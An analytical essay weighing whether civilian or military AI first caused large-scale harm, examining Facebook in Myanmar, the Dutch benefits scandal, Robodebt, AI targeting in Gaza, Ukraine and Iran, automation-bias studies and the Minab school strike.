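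The UN mission was more careful about saying Facebook caused violence than people often suggest. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", but the mission's report describes Facebook as "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate. The mission asked for an independent investigation into how far posts had led to violence. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence.

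The effect of Facebook's ranking is particularly hard to separate from everything else that went wrong. Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook could speak Burmese, and a site that showed posts in chronological order would have had the same problem. In July 2014 a false accusation of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. The violence subsided after the authorities blocked the site, but they had also imposed a curfew. Myanmar's army had already driven out some 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed.

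Myanmar is also not a clean example of harm from civilian use of AI, because soldiers and police did most of the killing. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that up to 700 military staff had worked on a secret propaganda campaign on Facebook, using pages that seemed to be about pop stars and national heroes. If Facebook's ranking algorithm did add to the death toll, it did so partly by spreading the military's propaganda to more people.

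The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved far fewer deaths, if any, but had a clearer link to software. From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to score benefit claims for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that officials reviewing the highest scores could not see the reasons for them. The authority then made many parents repay their whole subsidy, often tens of thousands of euros, over mistakes as small as a missing signature. The state has since recognised some 40,000 parents as victims. Families went deep into debt, and some lost their homes. More than a thousand of the victims' children spent time in care, although Statistics Netherlands found in 2022 that this was no more common than among similar families.

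The model selected whom to examine, but officials made the accusations, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents without needing a model, because they suspected a childminding agency. It is therefore unclear how many of the 40,000 were harmed because of a score. But one in 400 would be enough to reach a hundred people, and the actual proportion was very probably higher.

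In Australia the software almost certainly caused the harm, but it hardly counts as AI. The Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed that the person had earned this amount every fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost the job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on unemployment benefit, and the system would demand money back. A clerk with a calculator could have produced the same false debts more slowly. The government raised more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people before it dropped the method in 2019. Ministers and officials had been warned that the method might be illegal. A royal commission, which called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

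### Separate verdicts on adoption and harm

Civilians adopted today's AI first. They were using image recognition on their photographs while the Pentagon was still setting up Maven, and they had chatbots for about two years before Claude reached classified networks. The evidence for this is about as firm as any in the debate over military AI, at least for the United States, which publishes the most. Armies led only in rule-based automatic weapons, where they had no civilian competition.

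The answer on harm depends on what counts as AI. If rule-based software counts, Robodebt is a candidate, but so is the American warship *Vincennes*'s shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. As SIPRI recounts, the ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but the crew was under stress and took it for an attacking warplane. A definition loose enough to blame Aegis would also have to include the navigation computer that steered an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight into Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people, after airline staff changed its coordinates without telling the crew. It seems better to leave out all three cases and count only machine learning.

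On that definition, the Dutch tax authority, a civilian agency, was probably the first to do large-scale harm, if financial ruin is grave enough. If only deaths count, no purely civilian system has clearly killed a hundred people. Facebook's ranking may have contributed to many more deaths than that in 2017, but nobody has shown how many, and an army would bear most of the blame. The first clear case could therefore be a military system, and the main candidates are the targeting systems armies have used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

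## How does AI help choose targets, and where do errors come from?

If a decision-support system contributes to deaths, it does so as part of a chain of work by software and people. Armies divide this work differently, but most collect data, find a candidate target, compare it with existing records, look for civilians, choose a weapon, approve the strike, carry it out and assess the result. Errors can enter at every step. Suppose a drone films a lorry parked beside a warehouse.

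### From a drone video to a strike

Before anyone looks at the lorry, software may have helped choose what the drone films, for example by sending it to places where other sensors detected something unusual. Software can also combine video, satellite images and intercepted calls on one map. Most errors at this stage are gaps in the data. If the drone passes over only at noon, it won't record the families who sleep in the warehouse.

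Image recognition then marks the lorry as, say, a missile launcher, usually with a score for how likely the match is. Some systems score people instead, as Israel's Lavender did. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These figures don't show how often the software marked something harmless as a tank, which matters more to civilians than a missed tank. But the drop in snow illustrates a general weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes. Such systems are "trained, not programmed", so nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike their training data.

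Next, an analyst or a program compares the lorry with existing records. The warehouse may be on a list of weapons depots, and a language model may summarise old reports about its owner. These records can be out of date. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives outdated records as the likely cause of the Minab strike. A language model can also invent a detail or leave out the date of a report, and readers of a fluent summary have little reason to open the original.

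Software can help look for civilians by counting the people in a video or checking whether a building is on a list of schools. The count will miss anyone indoors. Commanders must also judge whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain. Experts in a report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, say armies should never hand that judgement to AI.

American forces used Maven in the Iran war to help choose weapons as well as targets, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Such software can list the aircraft and missiles within range and estimate the damage each would do. But the choice of weapon depends on the earlier steps, so if the records wrongly show an empty warehouse, a large bomb will look acceptable.

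A commander, often with a lawyer's advice, then approves or rejects the strike. The screen may show the label, the score and a summary without showing that all three come from one video taken in bad weather.

Speed can help civilians after the commander approves the strike, because a shorter gap between the last check and the impact makes it less likely that a bus will stop beside the lorry. An autonomous weapon, though, has to recognise the lorry again by itself, and it may pick out a different one.

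Software can compare pictures from before and after the strike to check whether the warehouse is still standing, but the pictures won't show who was inside. If the army records a success without finding out, the wrong label stays in the database and may become training data for the next model. Just Security notes that the Trump administration has significantly cut the resources for assessing civilian harm.

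### Why deaths can rise when accuracy improves

The number of people who die from such errors depends on how many candidates the army processes and how carefully people check them. The table below uses invented numbers for an army whose reviewers have 3,000 minutes a day between them. The number of wrong strikes is the number of candidates times the share wrongly marked times the share of those errors that review misses.

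| | Before AI | AI, many more candidates | AI, same number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per day | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Share wrongly marked | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong candidates per day | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Review per candidate | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Share of errors that review catches | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong strikes per day | 1 | 12 | 0.4 |
| Deaths per wrong strike | 5 | 5 | 5 |
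| Deaths per day from wrong strikes | 5 | 60 | 2 |

With many more candidates, deaths rise from 5 a day to 60, even though the software's error rate in marking them is less than half the analysts'. If review had stayed as good as before, there would have been 4 wrong strikes and 20 deaths a day. The other deaths occur because hurried reviewers miss 60% of the errors instead of 20%. The army might see little change in its own statistics, because the share of strikes that are wrong rises only from about 2.2% to about 2.4%, assuming reviewers pass every correct candidate.

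The tenfold increase in candidates is plausible. According to Just Security, the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. The software in the middle column would meet the standard in a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, which would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make errors no more often than trained human operators.

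AI lowers deaths if the product of the share of candidates wrongly marked, the share of errors missed and the deaths per wrong strike falls by a larger factor than the number of candidates grows. With the same software and an hour's review of each candidate, the army could process up to 125 candidates a day before deaths rose above the old level, but it would need two and a half times as many reviewers. Better warnings to civilians could also reduce deaths per wrong strike, but at 500 candidates a day, with review as good as before, that number would have to fall from 5 to 1.25 to keep total deaths at the old level.

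One argument for the faster system is that a war has only so many targets, so a quicker campaign may end sooner. If there are 5,000 candidates in all, the old method takes 100 days and kills 500 people by mistake, while the fast one takes 10 days and kills 600. These totals are much closer than the daily rates. But using AI at the old pace would kill 200, so the faster pace still kills 400 more people. The argument also assumes that an army with spare capacity won't look for more targets.

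The example leaves out bystanders who die when the army hits the right target. Their number would probably also grow with the number of strikes, even if the army identified every target correctly.

### Automation bias

The reviewers in the table get worse because they have less time, but they could also get worse through automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. People may act on wrong advice, or overlook a danger because no alarm went off. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, point to two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles that killed three people in 2003. The system's automatic tracking and identification failed, and its operators were used to leaving it on automatic settings. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice from a machine as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, is called algorithm aversion.

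Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing.

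Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence in what they know about AI.

This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem, because switching is not a mistake when the advice is right. The participants also needed help, since during practice, with no time limit, they identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing between two answers. Their background in AI explained very little of who switched.

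In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch if they had read that the AI was extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

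Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. Their estimates adjust for skill in the practice rounds and background in AI, but not for the three years between the surveys, during which ChatGPT came out.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from AI in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, and about four in nine rounds came with advice from AI, which makes roughly 524 trials. The paper counts 516, so its count almost certainly includes the trials where the cadet and the AI already agreed. Many people counted as rejecting good advice had probably just kept a correct answer. For the same reason, the 8.3% and 18.2% probably understate how often wrong advice swayed someone who had started with the right answer.

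There are two reasons to expect more automation bias in real targeting than in the experiments. First, the participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice, whereas someone reviewing Maven's proposals starts from the software's answer. Second, the advice in the experiments was wrong about half the time, and a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves. If the software wrongly marks half as many targets but reviewers miss twice the share of those errors, the number of wrong strikes stays the same.

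However, real operators can consult colleagues, usually have more than ten seconds, and know that people may die. The experiments also did not test whether people miss dangers when no alarm goes off. Both groups were volunteers answering a survey, so the results are better evidence of who is prone to automation bias than of how many errors a targeting team would catch.

### Does AI targeting save civilians?

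People also make targeting errors without AI. In August 2021 American forces followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed its driver, who was an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force review later found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss. Software that flagged the child might have given the crew a reason to wait.

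Software could also compare a new video with weeks of older footage, which a tired analyst cannot do. Critics accept part of this argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation sees a serious case for military AI in data processing and decision support, although it wants urgent attention to the risks. Just Security acknowledges that faster analysis could help armies reduce civilian harm.

The public evidence, however, is mainly about speed and staffing. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that the Pentagon had cut the time it takes to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. An army could use the time and staff it saves to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them.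 Judging by the numbers from Iran, the United States seems to have done a good deal of the latter.

A precise weapon can still hit a wrongly identified target, such as a school mistaken for a military building. In a sworn declaration of June 2026, quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief stated that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to work in Maven to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Roughly one weapon per target suggests that the weapons were accurate, but armies had guided bombs long before they had machine learning, and the ratio doesn't show whether the targets were correctly identified.

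To show that AI saves civilians, an army would have to compare civilian deaths with and without it in similar fighting, both per strike and in total. No army appears to have published such a comparison. The claim is plausible for an army that uses better software to strike the same number of targets more carefully. It is much less convincing for the campaign in Iran, where the pace of strikes rose sharply.

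### Can a person's approval amount to control?

American officials often answer worries about AI targeting by saying that a person approves the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, has said that humans make the final decisions, a statement that came up in the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also argues that human judgement remains central to targeting in the Iran war.

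On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that their concern extended beyond autonomous weapons to AI's growing role in identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and no serving military official. One of the groups, Human Rights Watch, had already called for a moratorium. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that these systems are hard to test and that their speed defeats the precautions meant to protect civilians.

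Cooper and the witnesses could both be right about the same strike, because a commander may be free to reject a target and still have no way of knowing that it is the wrong one. Just Security doubts that approving a system's final output counts as meaningful control if the operator has not examined the data and assumptions behind it.

It is unclear how much time people had for each target in Iran. One officer working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have less than a minute and a half for each. But many officers presumably shared the work, and planners may have prepared much of the first day's list long before the war.

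Reviewers need information from another source as well as more time, because looking at the same video again would not help much. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that a House bill from July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI. For the lorry beside the warehouse, that might mean asking someone who knows the neighbourhood. This could take hours, and the Pentagon values Maven largely because it saves time.

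## What harm has military AI done in Gaza and Ukraine?

One Israeli intelligence officer says he spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom software had marked for killing in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports his account and those of five other officers. All six served in the war that followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel. The investigation is probably still the most detailed public account of how AI has helped an army choose people to kill, but the Israeli military denies much of it.

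### What the three Israeli systems reportedly do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to bomb. One former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation. Lavender rates people, and Where's Daddy? tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts an officer when one enters the family home.

The officers told Abraham that Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned what to look for from data on known members. The commander of Unit 8200, the electronic intelligence unit that Microsoft later cut off from some of its services, had recommended such a machine in a 2021 book published under a pen name. The book's examples of incriminating signs include sharing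 a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Many civilians also do these things, especially in a war.

Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that this was the peak, and that the number depended on "where you set the bar", meaning the score at which a person becomes a target. Officers lowered the bar on days when they ran short of targets. At times they defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the software began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. The figure of 37,000 is therefore a poor guide to how many militants there were, and it is not a count of people killed.

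The error rate of about 10% comes from a check around two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually reviewed a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. If the rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 had no such link. The true number could easily have been higher, since a lower threshold lets in weaker matches. Lavender's training data also included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, so some people counted as correct may not have been fighters. A correct name could also lead to the wrong man, and B. said that most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

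In those 20 seconds, B. checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women. This check could not protect a civilian man wrongly marked as a target. At that speed, ten officers could check all 37,000 names in about 21 hours. The officers said the army had told them to rely on the software, so their reliance on it went beyond automation bias.

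Officers then usually waited for the target to go home. Surveillance could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house, which made people easier to find there than at a military site. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Human Rights Watch (2024) questions whether phone location is accurate enough for strikes. For junior targets, the air force used cheap unguided bombs that brought down the whole house, sometimes when the target wasn't inside.

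Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. In earlier wars it had allowed none. B. remembered that the limit fell from 15 to five after a week, then rose again. The lower limit had made it hard to attack when a whole family was at home. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths when the target was a battalion or brigade commander. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against ISIS, said that his forces usually allowed no civilian deaths for a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

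### What the Israeli military denies

In its 2024 reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using any AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts examine each target independently and that commanders weigh the expected civilian deaths for each strike. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a longer account (IDF, 2024, last updated in October 2026), it added that the Gospel only suggests places for an analyst to investigate, and that nobody may treat a person as a target merely because he is in Lavender's database.

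Most of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts can be true if the army ignored or suspended its rules in the first weeks. The denial that Israel tries to predict who is a militant is harder to believe. In 2023, before the war, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Abraham obtained a recording and the slides, so this evidence doesn't depend on anonymous witnesses. In the longer account, the military no longer explicitly denies prediction, but it does deny that the software selects targets by itself.

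The evidence for what happened after 7 October is weaker because it comes almost entirely from anonymous sources. Their accounts also differ on timing. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, while another source said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, most of the bombing of junior militants happened before the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists, when Lavender was still only an auxiliary tool.

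More witnesses have since come forward. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduces a documentary of the same name, for which Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the army's abbreviation for collateral damage. One officer recalls hundreds of cases in which he approved a bombing knowing that a family was at home, with a baby crying or a television on. The film is not fully independent of the 2024 investigation, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the testimony. He and Szor also chose not to dwell on the soldiers' motives, which makes the accounts harder to judge.

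Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026). Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues more specifically that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and doubts that its witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe. An army that didn't care about civilians would have no need to estimate their deaths, but the estimate protects people only if the army cancels the strike when the number is high, and a limit of 20 deaths would have prevented few strikes on family homes.

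### How many of the dead were civilians

Israeli military officials reportedly accepted in January 2026 that the war had killed about 70,000 people in Gaza, after disputing the health ministry's figures for most of the fighting. By September the ministry's count had passed 73,000, according to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer 2026, Reuters). The count doesn't separate fighters from civilians.

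The best evidence on the civilian share of deaths in Gaza comes from Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, describes a classified list of 47,653 people whom Israel considered active fighters. By May 2025 the military had recorded 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, about 8,900 in all. The health ministry had counted 53,000 deaths by then. If that count includes all 8,900, the other 83% were civilians. If only the certain deaths are counted as fighters, the civilian share is 86%.

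This overstates the civilian share to the extent that Israel killed fighters whom it could not name or who belonged to neither group. Many civilian deaths may also be unrecorded, which would raise the share. The military confirmed that the database exists. It did not dispute the figures when the reporters first asked, but three weeks later it called them incorrect without giving others. The highest Israeli figure, which a think tank attributed to military sources in June 2025, was 23,000 dead militants. Even that figure would mean that about 30,000 of the 53,000 dead were civilians.

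These figures cover the whole war, including shelling, gunfire and strikes on targets that officers found without software, so none of them shows how many people died because of AI.

### Three causes of civilian deaths

Software errors, the rules on acceptable civilian deaths and the decision to strike homes all contributed to civilian deaths, but probably not equally. An officer called A. gave the example of one militant at home with ten civilians. If Lavender marked 100 men, ten of them civilians, and the air force bombed each man at home with ten relatives, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians. The software's mistakes would cause 110 of those deaths, those of the ten men and their 100 relatives. The other 900 would be relatives of militants whom Lavender identified correctly, so they would have died even if the software had made no mistakes.

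Changing either of the other two causes would have made far more difference. If the air force had attacked the same 100 men when they were alone, ten civilians would have died. If the army had kept the limit at five civilian deaths per strike, it could not have bombed any of these houses with the families inside. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss a legal analysis that found Lavender violates humanitarian law. The title describes the army's whole procedure better than it describes the software, because a commander could have applied the same limit on civilian deaths to a handwritten list.

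The software matters more for how many men the army marked as targets. In earlier wars, officers had built the case against each person by hand, and the list held a few dozen senior militants. After 7 October the army decided that every member of Hamas's armed wing was a target, whatever his rank, but it had never kept track of the junior ones. It could not have carried out that decision quickly without something like Lavender. The three causes multiply one another's effects, because permission to bomb family homes leads to far more deaths when the list has thousands of names than when it has 30.

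By 10 November 2023, after 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51 days of the 2014 war. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 11,000 dead, some five times the roughly 2,250 Palestinians whom the United Nations counted for 2014. On this rough comparison, deaths per target must also have risen a good deal, perhaps doubling. AI can help explain the extra targets, but the looser limits and the strikes on homes better explain the extra deaths per target. Both tolls include people killed in ground fighting, though, and nobody outside the military knows how many of the 15,000 targets came from software.

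Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and could not have achieved it on this scale without AI. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, in which the chief of staff said that the air force had hit 1,500 targets and did not have 5,000 approved ones. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings."

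The story shows that the army was short of targets, but that its political leader was willing to bomb without them. Air forces in the Second World War destroyed whole cities without software. Ben Daniel is more persuasive when he writes that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. Officers and lawyers who would have refused to flatten a district may have been willing to approve bombing its houses one at a time.

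Later figures also suggest that the killing did not depend on Lavender. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (September 2025) reported data from ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, showing that the civilian share of deaths in the offensive that began that March was one of the highest of the war. Yet Abraham's sources had said in early 2024 that the army was no longer mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes were already damaged or destroyed. Unless the army had resumed this practice, Lavender mattered much less during the 2025 offensive than it had earlier in the war.

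AI probably contributed to large-scale harm in Gaza. The threshold of a hundred people is low by the standards of this war, and ten strikes like the one in A.'s example would reach it. One officer said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes of people marked by Lavender, so his account alone would be enough even if he exaggerated several times over. AI's contribution is probable rather than established because the military has released no targeting records. The strikes that Abraham describes by name don't establish it either, since they were aimed at senior commanders, whom Israeli intelligence presumably knew without Lavender's help. AI may have caused many thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have happened, but this is unproven.

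### Drones that guide themselves over the last stretch

In Ukraine, the main use of AI that might have killed a hundred people is aboard small attack drones. Human pilots still steer most of these drones into vehicles or soldiers, watching the camera feed through goggles. The radio link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings or comes within range of a jammer.

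Terminal guidance is meant to keep a drone on target even if the pilot loses contact. The pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works. A small computer aboard the drone then compares each new video frame with the last one, works out where the target has moved and steers towards it. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) shows a Ukrainian operator at a test site with one such drone, fitted with a module from the company The Fourth Law.

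A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres to its target in 18 seconds. If it has lost its link to the pilot, the pilot can't call off the attack when a soldier raises his hands or a civilian car pulls up. Smoke or a sharp turn can also make the software lose the target or fix on something that looks similar. But a person chose the target seconds earlier, so a drone whose software only steers it to that target is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

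Some Russian drones may be able to find, select and strike targets without an operator. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some designs can do this, and reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. She does not say that the drones over Kyiv selected their own targets. "Autonomous guidance" may only mean that a drone can find its way to fixed coordinates when Ukraine jams satellite navigation, which would make it more like a cruise missile than a weapon that selects its own targets. UNN's *Без GPS и постоянной связи* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists navigation, target recognition and course correction as separate uses of AI, and people often call a drone "AI-powered" when it does any one of them.

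This makes the drones hard to count, and there seems to be no reliable public total for 2026. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or about one in 200 of the nearly two million it bought that year. The share has very probably grown since then, but both armies can also get round jamming more cheaply by flying drones on long fibre-optic cables. Russia also keeps introducing new models. In October 2026 Kryzhanivska passed on a Ukrainian report of one called Koshchei, which has AI and obstacle avoidance but is for reconnaissance.

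Casualty estimates don't separate the two kinds of drone either. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament and army officer, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that drones of all kinds caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Nobody has published the share caused by drones with terminal guidance. It would be difficult to work out even from the wreckage, because a drone that can steer itself for the last ten seconds may have been under human control to the end.

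A rough estimate is still possible. Britain's defence ministry put Russian casualties in 2024 at about 430,000 killed and wounded. If drones caused 70% of these, and one in 200 of the drones had terminal guidance and hit as often as the rest, drones with terminal guidance killed or wounded about 1,500 people that year. Each of these figures could be badly wrong, many of the wounds were not serious, and the total would be split among several companies' systems. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the total is still over 100, and that excludes Ukrainian casualties and all casualties since 2024.

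So self-guiding drones have probably been involved in large-scale harm in this war too, with soldiers as most of the victims. The AI accounts for only the hits that a pilot would have missed, and the next drone would have hit some of those targets anyway.

The best-documented attacks on civilians were mostly the work of people. United Nations monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed by short-range drones up to April 2025. A UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with drones around the city of Kherson for months, chasing people on foot and in cars. The pilots could see whom they were attacking. These deaths are harms of drone warfare rather than of AI, and they give reason to doubt that a human pilot is much protection when the pilot wants to kill civilians.

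### Have drones already killed on their own?

The best-known claim that an autonomous drone has attacked people comes from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating convoys in 2020. The convoys belonged to the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander fighting the internationally recognised government. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish helicopter drone that circles an area, then dives and explodes. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator.

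Many news outlets reported this as the first killing by an autonomous robot, but the panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that the one in question had chosen its own target. STM, the manufacturer, says the drone cannot attack a person unless an operator presses the button. We may never know what happened. If the drone did act alone, it would be a milestone for autonomous weapons but hardly an example of large-scale harm, because its warhead is far too small to kill a hundred people at once.

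There are more reports from Ukraine of drones that find and strike targets without an operator, but none includes a count of victims. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned in 2026 that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, which implies he thought people were still leading them. Large-scale harm from drones that choose their own targets is unproven.

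## What part did AI play in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, an Iranian city near the Strait of Hormuz, while parents were arriving to collect their children. This single attack killed more than 150 people, and researchers know nearly all of their names. The deaths in Gaza, by contrast, came from thousands of strikes, few of which outsiders can trace to a particular system. Whether the Minab strike counts as large-scale harm from AI depends on what the software did, and reports about that changed a good deal between March and September.

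### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the school's staff then telephoned parents, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, but a teacher who survived remembered the first missile hitting the school steps at around 11:16. In the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, one father said he had arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when an explosion threw him backwards.

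Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least two missiles, while other accounts give three. After the first explosion, the principal moved some of the children to a prayer room, and the next missile hit that room. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* asks whether American officers fired again without checking what the first missile had done. Witnesses said the explosions came less than a minute apart. If they are right, nobody had time to check.

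The missiles were almost certainly American. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. But by mid-September the U.S. government had not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). In June, President Trump said both "nobody did that on purpose" and "I don't think it was us".

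Published death tolls range from about 150 to 175. The highest, at least 175, came from Iranian state media in the first two weeks. Iranian officials more often gave 168, which Amnesty International (2026) also used in March. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has found the names of at least 157 people killed, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger.

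The lower figures are more credible because Iran's government had no obvious reason to reduce the number. It used the deaths heavily in its propaganda, and its footballers wore "#168" pins on their way to the World Cup. An early overcount is also easy to explain, because about 40% of the bodies were at first impossible to identify.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Commercial satellite images showed all of this, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still classed the building as part of the base. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot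 on the target list in the same area, but could not say whether the Americans had missed the depot or mistaken the school for it.

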